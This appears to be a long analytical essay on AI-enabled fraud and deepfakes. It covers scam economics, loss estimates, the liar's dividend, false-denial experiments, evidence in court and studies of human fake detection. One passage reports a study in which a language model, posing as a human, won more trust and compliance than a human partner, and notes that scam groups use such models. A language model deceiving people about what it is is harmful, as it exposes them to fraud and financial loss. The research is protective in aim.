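Scammers who can't afford to talk to everybody have to pick their targets. Herley modelled a scammer who, shown one potential victim and one other person, could tell which was which 90 per cent of the time. When 1 person in 100 was a potential victim and a success earned nine times the cost of a failure, the most profitable plan was to approach 34 per cent of the potential victims and 1.3 per cent of everyone else. If the cost of a conversation falls to an eleventh and the gain stays the same, the most profitable plan is to approach 82 per cent of the potential victims and 18 per cent of everyone else. Many people who used to be safe because they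 weren't worth approaching then become profitable targets, even though nobody has become more gullible.

Scammers who have the capacity to talk to doubters also no longer need the absurd story. They can send a plausible first message, so the most familiar warning sign disappears.

Herley (2016) argued in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that criminals who prey on internet users need either costs that scale well or an efficient way of finding good targets. This also matters for the 2009 argument, whose conclusion depended on victims being rare, and they were rare partly because conversation was expensive.

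*Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, from Cognition and Culture, criticises Herley's explanation for the emails. It points out that he had no data on which emails succeed, and suggests that the Nigerian ones may come from inexperienced scammers using an easy old formula. That may be true, but research inside scam operations supports the broader claim that labour costs decide whom scammers pursue.

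*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from operations that win people's affection by text over weeks or months and then steer them into fake cryptocurrency investments. In one division in Myanmar, with about 300 staff, 87 per cent made first contact and built trust, while the rest handled the theft, management and technical work. Workers had to find out a target's job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, and the team then decided whether to continue. Many of the workers were victims of trafficking.

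The researchers also tested whether AI could do the trust-building. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners whom they believed to be human, though one was a language model. They trusted the model more, and 46 per cent complied with its requests, compared with 18 per cent for the human. With so few people the exact gap is unreliable, and doing what a stranger asks in a study is very different from handing over your savings. But if the model is only about as good as a human operator and costs far less, scammers can drop much of their filtering. The insiders told the researchers that scam organisations already use language models widely.

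Cheap conversation could also help people fight scammers. Herley suggested flooding scammers with false targets, since in his model a tenfold fall in the density of real victims could cut the number they found a thousandfold. *The Imitation Game (2025)* describes a similar use of chatbots, which posed as potential victims in conversations with 53 sellers of illicit services across 98 Telegram groups. However, decoys work by wasting labour, so they should do the most damage to scammers who still employ people. If the scammer also uses software, a wasted conversation costs pennies, at least until a human takes over to collect the money.

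### Who bears the loss

The users Herley described in 2009 had little to lose partly because their banks refunded stolen money. American rules limited a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer reported it within two days, and several large banks promised full refunds. A phishing victim therefore lost mostly time. But scammers who clone voices or pose as bosses usually persuade victims to send the money themselves, and banks often don't refund payments that the customer authorised.

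Losses can also be ruinous. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. Its report *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) attributes the growth in losses since 2020 largely to a sharp rise in the number of people losing $100,000 or more. Among Americans aged 60 and over, such cases account for about 68 per cent of reported losses, according to Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*.

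An average loss can understate how much a risk matters to the person facing it. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100,000 is an average loss of $100, but someone whose whole retirement depends on that money would sensibly pay more than $100 to remove the risk, just as people pay more for house insurance than they expect to get back.

Other people often bear the harm as well. An employee who skips a check on a payment saves a couple of minutes but risks the employer's money, so a choice that is rational for the employee can be disastrous for the firm. A parent who loses everything to a scammer may need support from children who never saw the message.

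All of this badly weakens the claim that individuals have little to lose. It does less to weaken Herley's comparison for the whole country, because he had already counted the full $60 million as if users bore all of it, and moving a loss from a bank to its customer doesn't change the total. Overturning the comparison would require a much larger total, and total losses are now much larger.

### The sum with current losses

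An updated estimate assumes that 250 million American adults are online and that an hour of their time is worth $30, about twice Herley's figure. A minute of vigilance a day then costs each person $182.50 a year, and the country $45.6 billion. The table shows how much time people could spend on vigilance each day before it cost more than it saved, first if it prevented every loss, which is impossible, and then if it prevented a quarter of them, which is a guess.

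| Losses counted | Total | Per adult | Break-even time per day, all losses prevented | Break-even time per day, a quarter prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related complaints to the FBI, 2025 | $0.9bn | $4 | 1.2 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Fraud reported to the FTC, 2025 | $15.9bn | $64 | 21 seconds | 5 seconds |
| All complaints to the FBI, 2025 | $20.9bn | $84 | 27 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Consumer Federation of America estimate, 2025 | $148.2bn | $593 | 195 seconds | 49 seconds |
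| FTC's highest estimate, 2024 | $195.9bn | $784 | 258 seconds | 64 seconds |

The FBI and FTC totals can't be added together because the FTC's database includes complaints made to the FBI. The two largest figures are attempts to account for victims who never report. The consumer federation's figure comes from the summary in beSpacific.

Measured against reported losses, a minute of vigilance a day still costs two to three times as much as all the fraud it could prevent, far below Herley's ratio of more than 250. Using the FTC's highest estimate of losses, that minute would pay for itself if it prevented just under a quarter of all fraud. Herley's claim that the advice does far more harm than the crime therefore no longer clearly holds for fraud as a whole.

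The figure changed partly because it counts all fraud, while he counted only phishing. Advice that deals only with spotting AI fakes is more fairly compared with AI-related losses, which justify about one second of effort a day. The consumer federation's estimate of $6.3 billion would raise that to about eight seconds. Victims don't always notice that AI was used, so the true figure is probably above one second.

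Estimates of total losses also vary widely. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to the government or a Better Business Bureau, so the total depends heavily on how much the other victims lost. For older Americans alone, its estimates for 2024 run from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, depending on the method. If the higher estimates are right, the effort vigilance takes is less of a concern than whether another minute of it would really stop a quarter of fraud.

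This calculation doesn't count victims' distress or the harm done when people reject genuine messages. It also omits the time victims spend clearing up, but that matters less than it did in 2009, when Herley estimated that phishing victims' time was worth more than the money stolen. Ten hours for each of the 3 million reports to the FTC would add only $0.9 billion. Today's losses also reflect the care people already take. If everyone stopped being careful, losses would rise, so Herley's ceiling applies to extra vigilance, not to habits people already have.

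### When a single check pays

A check on one request is much easier to justify than a minute a day. It pays when

(chance of fraud) × (loss prevented) > (cost of the check)

Suppose an employee gets an email asking for a $5,000 transfer and calls the sender on a known number to check. The call takes two minutes, which costs $1 at $30 an hour. The call saves money on average if more than one such request in 5,000 is fraudulent. That threshold is one in 50 for a $50 payment and one in 100,000 for a $100,000 payment.

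The employee only needs to know whether the chance of fraud is above the threshold. The cost of checking should include the time of the person who picks up the phone, which raises the threshold for the $5,000 transfer to about one in 2,500. The threshold should also be higher if the check misses some frauds. A loss that would ruin someone should count for more than its face value, which lowers the threshold.

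National figures give a rough idea of how many checks are worth making. People reported losing more than $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, according to the FTC. If each check cost $1 and the checks stopped all of those losses, the savings would pay for 3.5 billion checks, or 14 a year for each of 250 million adults. If they stopped half, the savings would pay for seven each. Fourteen checks take 28 minutes a year, while a minute of vigilance a day takes about six hours. People would have to make the checks when money is at stake, as with a large payment, a change of bank details or a frightened call from a relative who needs cash.

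Checking only high-risk requests saves a lot of money. At $1 a call, the reader with 10,000 messages would spend $10,000 calling every sender. Calling only about the 200 requests for money, passwords or new bank details would cost $200 and stop the same fakes.

The loss to put in the formula is sometimes much larger than the first payment. In the scams that Gressel and colleagues studied, victims made a first investment, saw fake profits and could often withdraw some real money. They came under pressure to invest large sums only after they trusted the platform. Someone considering a $200 first deposit that could lead to $50,000 in losses should treat it as a $50,000 decision and ask someone other than the new friend who recommended it.

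The employee does the checking but the firm keeps the money it saves, so the firm has to make checking part of the job and allow time for it. It can free some of that time by dropping rules that achieve little. *Comply or die is dead*, a study of 126 employees, found that they saw a conflict between security and getting their work done, so they are more likely to follow a rule that covers a few named kinds of payment than an instruction to be careful with everything.

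Herley's argument is therefore still a strong one against asking people to be on guard all the time. Even if the highest loss estimates are right and a minute a day would be worth spending, a few well-placed checks could prevent many of the largest losses with a small fraction of the effort.

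## The case that doubt will become general

Herley's calculation leaves out what people lose when they disbelieve things that are true. According to the third position, this will be the main harm of AI deception. Fakes could do lasting damage even if they fool very few people, because anyone who knows that software can fake a video has a reason to doubt a real one.

In a 2019 article on deepfakes, the American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron described how that doubt helps liars. Someone caught on a genuine recording can call it fake, and the excuse becomes more believable as the public hears more about deepfakes. They called this benefit the liar's dividend. The liar doesn't have to make a deepfake or even show that one exists.

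### Recordings as a backstop

The philosopher Regina Rini argued in 2020 that recordings also matter when nobody is watching them. People learn most of what they know about public life from other people, and recordings keep those people honest in two ways. A recording can correct a false statement, as when a tape contradicts an official's account of a meeting. The possibility of being recorded also makes people more careful about what they say. Rini called this role an "epistemic backstop" ("epistemic" means related to knowledge). Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, considers her argument more substantial than Don Fallis's, the other main one in the philosophical literature.

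If Rini is right, the damage will be hard to see. An official who expects to get away with calling a recording of a meeting fake can lie about what happened there, and the public will hear an ordinary spoken lie. But video has discouraged such lies only since cameras became widely available in the 1960s, and most people began carrying a camera in their phones only in the 2000s. Societies have lived without this check before, though they were easier to lie to.

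### What a video is worth

Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, was more concerned with the recordings themselves. Nobody has time to verify everything, Fallis wrote in *Seeing is not believing*, so people need some sources they can trust without checking, and video has been one of them. People trusted video partly because faking it was slow and expensive, according to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019).

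Fallis's *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) argues that deepfakes reduce the information a video carries. It uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account, on which a signal carries information about an event to the extent that it changes the event's probability.

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a minister took a bribe. If the minister did, there is a 50 per cent chance that a video of it will come out. If the minister didn't, there is some chance, f, that a fake video will come out anyway, and the viewer can't tell the two apart by looking. Once a video appears, the probability that the minister took the bribe is

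(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × f)

| Chance of a fake video if the minister is innocent (f) | Probability of the bribe after a video appears | Information carried, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 3.1 |
| 5% | 53% | 2.4 |
| 25% | 18% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 10% | 0 |

One bit corresponds to a doubling of the probability. When fakes are rare, the video nearly settles whether the minister is guilty. When f is 25 per cent, the same genuine video leaves the viewer thinking that the minister is probably innocent, and when f is 50 per cent, it doesn't change the viewer's opinion.

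Teaching people to think more clearly wouldn't restore the lost belief, because the viewer already reasons correctly in every row. Being better at spotting fakes would help. If viewers accepted 90 per cent of genuine videos and only 20 per cent of fakes, a video that passed their inspection would raise the probability to 50 per cent even with f at 25 per cent.

The argument depends on how large f gets, where f is the chance that somebody makes a convincing fake of this particular event. Cheap software makes such a fake possible, but someone still has to want to make it. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares, 2022) uses models of animal signalling to argue that deepfakes may produce more false positives and still pose a negligible threat. In the example, a rise in f from 1 to 2 per cent would lower the viewer's belief only from 85 to 74 per cent. For a head of government during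 a war, f could be far higher than 2 per cent.

### Believing by default

Few people calculate like Fallis's viewer. According to truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in 2014, people believe what they are told unless something makes them suspicious. This serves them well because most messages are honest. If 99 in 100 are honest, a person who believes them all is right 99 per cent of the time without any effort.

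The theory gives some reason to expect trust to last. Parents will go on believing calls that seem to come from their daughter as long as nearly all of them do. But it takes only a trigger to make people suspicious, and Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) note in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* that the trigger can come from a person's surroundings as well as from the message or its source. They suggest that public discussion of deepfakes during recent wars and the 2024 American election may have made people quicker to suspect them. If so, news about fakes could weaken this default trust long before fakes become common in most people's lives. Separate experiments have tested whether warnings have this effect.

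People also tend to believe denials by default. A careful viewer would learn almost nothing from a minister calling an incriminating video fake, since guilty and innocent ministers have the same reason to say so. A viewer who believes by default may accept the denial.

### Five experiments on false denials

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the first experiments on whether such denials work. Five surveys between February 2021 and November 2022 included a total of 15,287 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some watched a short clip and others read a transcript.

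In four of the studies, participants then saw either no response from the politician or a false claim, written by the researchers, that the story was misinformation. One version of the claim created uncertainty by stressing how hard it has become to know what is true. The other tried to rally supporters by blaming the politician's opponents. Participants rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

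Two of these studies used the same design to compare text with video. The table shows the gain in support compared with no response, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists regard 0.2 as a medium effect.

| False claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear gain | No clear gain |
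| Rallying supporters | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear gain | 0.14 |

The gains in support from falsely calling a text story misinformation are large for a single short statement. In the 2021 study, 44 per cent of those who read the story without a response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who also read a false claim of misinformation. Across the four studies, rallying raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party and by 0.17 among members of the opposing party. Members of the opposing party moved on average from strong disagreement to disagreement, so most would presumably still have voted against the politician.

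The evidence that fear of fakes produced these gains is weaker. The remaining study compared the uncertainty claim with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The uncertainty claim beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations but beat the plain denial by only 0.06, which could easily be chance. Politicians denied things long before deepfakes, and Schiff and colleagues accept that the dividend may be no bigger now than it was then. They add that plain denials may also work better now that people expect false information, but their design couldn't test this.

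Belief in the scandal didn't always fall either. Three of the studies that used silence as the comparison found no clear change. In the last study to use that comparison, participants were asked more directly whether the politician "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44 per cent to about 35.

None of the four studies found that the claims reduced general trust in the media compared with silence. This is the best evidence against the idea that each false denial reduces confidence in everything else. However, only 23 to 33 per cent of participants who saw no denial trusted the media, so trust had little room to fall. Participants also saw only one or two denials, while the public hears them for years. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a misinformation claim than after an apology, perhaps because an apology confirms that the reporters were right.

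### Whether video still protects the truth

It is reassuring that false claims had so little effect against video in these results. Schiff and colleagues had expected people to think video was harder to fake than text. Some of the gap between video and text may come from the wording of the denials, since denying a text only meant calling the story untrue, while denying a video meant alleging a deepfake.

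Their last data are from November 2022, before most people had used an image or video generator. Between the two video studies, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 per cent, and the one successful denial of a video came in the later study. Awareness may not be the reason, because that study also used a different pool of participants and ran just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high. The same researchers later suggested, in Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, that such denials may become more believable as awareness grows.

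Grohmann and colleagues tested video again in early 2024, with 182 people in Germany, most of them students. The participants watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech and read an allegation that the speaker had been drunk. They then read either an apology from the politician or a false claim by the politician that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored about 1.2 points higher after the false claim than after the apology. Participants were also more inclined to think the video had been manipulated. On a scale where 4 meant "undecided", their ratings rose from 4.1 to 5.2 for one clip and from 3.3 to 4.1 for the other.

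This seems to contradict the American result, but Schiff and colleagues compared false claims about video with silence, not with an apology. Apologising for a drunken speech is a confession, which presumably loses a politician support. In Grohmann and colleagues' analysis, greater belief that the clip was fake accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22 points. The participants also had no stake in the politicians, whom they couldn't vote for. General trust in the media did not differ between the groups, though people who thought the clip was fake tended to trust the media less.

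The German experiment shows that an unsupported sentence can make people doubt a genuine video, but it is still unclear whether the liar ends up better off than by saying nothing. Researchers could answer this by repeating the American comparison with people who have seen what current video generators can do.

### Genuine footage in 2025 and 2026

On 2 September 2025, President Trump said that a video of items being thrown from an upstairs window of the White House was AI-generated. His press team had seemed to confirm hours earlier that the video was real (Price, 2025, *Trump says video showing items thrown from White House is AI*). Trump also said, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI" (Newsday, 2025). Farid, a forgery expert, found the shadows in the video physically consistent. Little was at stake, and the press team's earlier statement made Trump's claim easy to doubt.

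In March 2026, during the second week of the Iran war, rumours spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, reported that people shared a frame of his video press briefing that seemed to show six fingers on one hand, and concluded that AI had made the whole video. He then posted a video from a café in which he held up both hands, but sceptics argued that it was fake too because his coffee should have spilled.

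The footage was genuine. Tuquero matched the beams and shelves behind Netanyahu to an older video of the same café, and the café posted its own pictures of the visit. GetReal Security, a detection company Farid co-founded, found no sign of AI, though two university researchers who also analysed the videos got mixed results.

Software made the confusion worse. In the Greek article *«Είναι AI»* ("It's AI"), Βλαχάκης (2026) reported that one detection tool rated the café video "96.9% AI". BOOM (2026) reported that Grok, xAI's chatbot, called the press briefing fake because of the supposed sixth finger. Counting fingers was once good advice for spotting AI images, but here it led people to reject a real one.

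The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms in nine days. That count would include posts mocking or denying the rumour, so it doesn't measure how many people believed it. Still, Netanyahu, a head of government with a press office, needed several attempts to show that he was alive. Few private people could call on a café, a fact checker and a forensic firm to help them do the same. Alberto Fittarelli of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab observed in the lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) that checking everything is exhausting and that not everyone has the means to do it.

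A true claim that images are fake can also cast doubt on genuine ones. After riots in France on 17 October 2026, President Macron said that AI-generated images of events that never happened had circulated. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that he didn't say which images he meant. Fabricated pictures of the protests were online, but so was genuine footage of fires and looting. A viewer who heard only Macron's remark couldn't tell which to discount.

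### "This could be AI" in court

In court, a judge has to decide how much weight to give such an objection. Βλαχάκης describes a lawsuit over a fatal crash in which a Tesla was driving itself. In 2023 the company's lawyers argued that Elon Musk's recorded statements at a 2016 conference might be deepfakes, because someone so famous is a frequent target. In Fallis's terms, they were claiming that f is high for celebrities. The recording had been on YouTube for years. The judge, Evette Pennypacker, called the argument deeply troubling and ordered Musk to testify under oath. The encyclopedia entry *Liar's dividend* reports that a lawyer for Guy Reffitt, who was accused of taking a handgun to the Capitol riot of January 2021, also suggested that evidence might be AI-generated. The jury convicted Reffitt.

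Both attempts failed, but an objection can be useful without persuading anyone. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, considers the International Criminal Court, where phone videos may be the only evidence left when witnesses are dead or in hiding. It takes one sentence to say that a video might be AI, but answering may require the original file, the phone, platform records and an expert. An accused commander who loses the argument can still delay the trial and make it more expensive.

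If judges demanded full forensic proof for every clip, they would lose much genuine evidence from war zones. But if they ignored objections until someone proved a fake, a defendant without money for experts could not challenge a fake. Under Dashti's proposal, the side that offers a video explains where it came from and how investigators preserved it. The objector then has to give a concrete reason for doubt, such as a conflict between the file's history and the story told about it, and can't just say that videos can be deepfaked. The judges order a closer review only if the objector gives such a reason, and the review is proportionate to how much the video matters. The accused never has to prove that anything is fake, since the court's statute forbids shifting the burden of proof. The court has not yet ruled on a deepfake objection, so nobody knows whether the scheme would work.

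Judges and jurors can't settle whether a photograph is real just by looking at it. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) reports an experiment in which 136 people without forensic training each judged 20 photographs of the kind that turn up in small disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. Half were real. The participants got 64.8 per cent right. They caught 65.4 per cent of the fakes but also called 35.8 per cent of the real photographs fake, which gives a d' of about 0.76.

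Participants caught 48.5 and 51.0 per cent of the fake images from the two best generators, which Tan and colleagues describe as indistinguishable from chance. That slightly understates the participants' skill, because they called only 35.8 per cent of real images fake. Catching 48.5 per cent of fakes with that false-alarm rate gives a d' of about 0.33, which is poor but better than guessing.

Real receipts fared worst, with participants judging 51.3 per cent of them fake. They often pointed to creases or crooked text, which are normal on thermal paper. Tan and colleagues had told the participants that some images were synthetic, and gave them none of the testimony or paperwork that comes with a real dispute. People who aren't looking for fakes would surely reject fewer receipts. But an opponent who says "this could be AI" makes a judge look for fakes in much the same way.

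If people judged the bribery video as well as these participants judged photographs, inspecting it would help little. With f at 25 per cent, a video that passed their inspection would raise the probability of the bribe to 29 per cent, compared with 18 per cent without inspection.

AI models would not help to show that a genuine exhibit is real either. Tan and colleagues tested four leading models, which never labelled a real photograph fake but on average caught only 5.9 per cent of the fakes from the generator that was hardest to detect. A model's "real" label is weak evidence if the model also labels nearly every good forgery real.

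### Who vouches for the recording

Courts have never accepted pictures without question. They already have experts, cross-examination, penalties for cheating and rules for authenticating evidence, and Dashti agrees with the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn that these safeguards are a reason not to panic. Habgood-Coote argues that trust in a photograph rests on the whole practice behind it. This is also a reply to Rini and Fallis, since it implies that recordings were never a backstop on their own.

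In the bribery example, f therefore depends on the source. A flood of fakes from anonymous accounts raises f for anonymous clips but needn't raise it for clips from a broadcaster that checks its footage, so a viewer who knows where a clip came from has no reason to doubt all clips equally. The reply assumes that viewers keep sources apart, and the people who rejected Netanyahu's press briefing did not. It also helps less with footage from a bystander who films a police beating or a villager who films an airstrike, because no institution vouches for it. These are the recordings that most often contradict powerful people.

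Fact-checks are the other remedy. In one study, Schiff and colleagues showed some participants a fact-check rejecting the politician's false claim, and the politician's gain disappeared. That gain was only 0.08 standard deviations, so this was an easy test. Other experiments concern fake scandals rather than false denials. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) found with 2,085 participants that journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage a fake scandal video did to an innocent politician. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reported a study in which fact-checks did not undo all of the damage.

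Rebutting a false denial is often harder than exposing a fake. One impossible detail, such as a soldier's third hand, can expose a forgery, but no single detail proves that a video is real. Fact checkers could vouch for Netanyahu's video because they found other pictures of the café. Systems that record a file's origin when the camera creates it may eventually help, but most footage won't have such a record for years. Dashti therefore wants judges to treat a missing record as neutral, because treating it as a sign of forgery would mean presuming that nearly every witness with an ordinary phone had faked the video.

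## Whether people can learn to recognise AI fakes

If people can learn to tell fakes from genuine recordings by looking and listening, they don't need to doubt both. This would be the simplest support for the hopeful position, and it would spare honest people much of the suspicion that the third position predicts. Researchers usually test the skill by showing people a mix of fake and genuine items and asking which are which. Untrained people do poorly. Training helps for a while, but nobody seems to have tested whether it still helps when the software that makes the fakes improves.

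### How well untrained people do

*As good as chance* (Diel and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, is the best baseline for its time. Participants were right 55.5 per cent of the time overall, where guessing would give 50. They did best on audio (62.1 per cent), followed by video (57.3), images (53.2) and text (52.0). Diel and colleagues call this chance level because the range of plausible values for each figure includes 50 per cent. But the audio range is based on only eight results and runs from 38 to 83 per cent, which is too wide to show that people were guessing.

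Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies of still images of faces, with 13,197 participants. Accuracy was almost the same, at 56.1 per cent, and they concluded that people do better than chance. Under either description, the ability is very small. If half the faces are fake and people don't favour answering "real" or "fake", 56 per cent correct is a d' of about 0.3. Participants also recognised real faces more often than fake ones.

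People spot some fakes less often than they would by guessing. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested people on faces made by StyleGAN3, a face generator that learns by competing with a second program trained to detect its fakes. Untrained people of ordinary ability spotted about 31 per cent of the fake faces. "Super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at remembering and matching faces, spotted only 41 per cent. One explanation is that such software produces average-looking faces, which people find familiar and take for real.

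In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people from two recordings of each. When 300 listeners labelled single clips as real or AI-generated, they correctly labelled 67.4 per cent of the real voices and 60.8 per cent of the clones. Another 304 listeners, who had not been told that AI might be involved, heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking. They judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the typical listener said "same person" 11 per cent of the time.

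The matching result is more worrying for fraud, since someone who answers the phone wonders who is calling, not whether the voice is synthetic. Listeners did better with longer clips, but the average clip lasted only about five seconds. They also didn't know the speakers, and a mother might do better with her daughter's voice. Familiarity doesn't seem to help people with pictures, though. One study of celebrity faces states its result in its title, *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*.

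Three studies cover recent video generators, and all used silent clips. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) showed 87 people 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips of films, historical scenes and nature. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) showed 973 Americans everyday scenes, half of them from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used five-second clips of one person speaking, made with seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026.

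| Study | Items | Fakes recognised | Genuine items recognised | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Voices | 60.8% | 67.4% | 0.7 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Film, history and nature videos | 57% | 64% | 0.5 |
| Xue and colleagues | Everyday videos | 61.5% | 63.5% | 0.7 |
| Shykula and colleagues | Videos of people speaking | 52.6% | 76.0% | 0.8 |

Xue and colleagues published their own d'. The others follow from the two percentages in each row.

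Shykula and colleagues describe their viewers' 52.6 per cent detection rate as near chance, but those viewers called only 24 per cent of the real clips fake, so they were doing better than guessing. The same was true of the people who judged photographs for Tan and colleagues. Shykula's viewers did slightly better than everyone else in the table, but were more trusting.

How often people spot a fake also depends on how the software made it. In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, people caught 79 per cent of the clips made by animating a still image, 49 per cent of the real videos that software had extended beyond the original frame, and only 43 per cent of the clips made from a written description. Viewers labelled fewer than half of all the clips AI when exactly half were, which counts slightly against the study's conclusion that viewers tend to assume a clip is synthetic. That conclusion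 fits only the real nature footage, about 52 per cent of which viewers took for AI.

People are better at spotting a fake when they can compare it with a genuine clip. The 36 observers in *Real or Synthetic?* (2026) could reliably say which of two clips was synthetic. A viewer with a d' of 0.8 and no bias towards answering "real" or "fake" gets about 66 per cent of single clips right, but picks the fake from a pair about 71 per cent of the time. However, a person looking at a suspicious video rarely has the genuine version to compare it with.

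Laboratory scores also come from people who know to look for fakes. If someone answered 10,000 calls, 100 of them from clones, and judged them as Barrington's listeners judged clips, they would catch 61 clones and wrongly doubt about 3,200 genuine callers. Outside the laboratory, people presumably doubt far fewer genuine callers and miss more clones.

### What training changes

Most training teaches people to look for generators' typical mistakes. A common list has five kinds: impossible bodies (merged fingers, too many teeth), a glossy or cinematic look, objects that couldn't work or lettering that makes no sense, physically impossible shadows and reflections, and culturally or historically unlikely scenes.

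Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five ways of teaching this. They recruited 1,200 Americans, kept 1,112 after quality checks, and divided them at random into six groups. The first group got no training. The second read short tips on the five kinds of mistake, and the third read the same tips with an example image for each. The fourth played a game in which they had 30 seconds to click on the mistake in each example. The fifth got no tips, but judged ten images and learned after each whether they were right. The sixth read a paragraph on how image generators work.

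Everyone then judged ten fake and five real images. Two weeks later, the 764 people who came back judged another 15.

| Group | Fakes recognised, same day | Genuine images recognised, same day | Fakes recognised, two weeks later | Genuine images recognised, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.3% | 84.0% | 63.5% | 81.7% |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 83.0% | 68.1% | 81.0% |
| Tips with example images | 74.3% | 80.0% | 68.4% | 80.2% |
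| Game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 61.5% | 82.7% |
| Judging with feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 63.6% | 84.9% |
| How generators work | 64.5% | 84.0% | 64.0% | 81.4% |

On the day of training, only the two groups given tips clearly beat the untrained group at catching fakes, by 7.5 points for written tips and 13 points for tips with images. Two weeks later, no group was clearly ahead.

The people who saw example images also called more of the real images fake, 20 per cent compared with 16 per cent in the untrained group. If the untrained group had been equally suspicious but no more skilled, it would have caught about 67 per cent of the fakes. Nearly half of the 13-point gain therefore came from a greater readiness to say "fake", and the rest came from skill.

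Geissler and colleagues concluded that the training didn't make people more sceptical of real images, but their results don't rule it out. They had decided in advance that a loss of up to 5 points would be too small to matter. For the tips with images, the plausible range ran from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 9.

They then registered their predictions and repeated the experiment with 600 new people. Tips with images worked better than before. People given them caught 81.1 per cent of the fakes, against 68.5 per cent for the untrained group, and recognised real images about as well (83.1 against 83.3 per cent). The game raised the share of fakes caught to 77.7 per cent but cut the share of real images recognised to 74.8 per cent. Its players had a d' of about 1.4, the same as people with no training, so the game had only made them more suspicious.

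In the repeat, the group that saw tips with images still caught more fakes two weeks later, 77.5 per cent against 68.9. But its advantage in d', a measure of how well people tell real from fake, had shrunk from about 0.4 to less than 0.2, and in the first experiment from about 0.2 to less than 0.1.

A longer lesson from an expert might have a more lasting effect. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 American intelligence analysts a 30-minute session in 2024. At first, the analysts were no better than the public at recognising AI fakes. They judged one set of 40 images before the session and another set of 40 after it, and half of them saw the sets in the opposite order.

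The training tested by Kamali and colleagues seems to have worked, mainly on the fakes, but less well than the headline figures suggest. Comparing each set of images with itself before and after the session gives a gain in accuracy of 5 or 6 points overall, with roughly 8 points on AI images and 3 on real ones. The paper reports gains of 9 points overall and 14.2 on real images, which would make this a rare case of training that mainly restores trust in genuine pictures. However, it calculates those figures by subtracting one group's change from the other's. Both groups had the training, so the subtraction cancels its effect and leaves the difference in difficulty between the two sets. The paper's separate calculation of d', a measure of how well people tell real images from fakes, avoids this problem and shows a rise of 0.36, with a small, uncertain shift towards calling images fake.

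The analysts' session included seven real photographs with ordinary flaws, such as compression blur, to teach them that a flaw doesn't prove an image was made by AI. This may explain why they didn't start rejecting real images. Kamali and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues in which training raised accuracy on fake faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real ones by 5. Chen and colleagues suspected that the drop came from a lack of real faces in the training.

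Practice with feedback seems to help less than people might expect. Ten rounds of it didn't help participants in an experiment by Geissler and colleagues. Gray and colleagues improved people's detection of StyleGAN3 faces in about five minutes, but they combined feedback with labelled examples, such as a face with a tooth in the exact middle. Training on voices has been less successful so far. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices, but the listeners still couldn't tell them from human ones.

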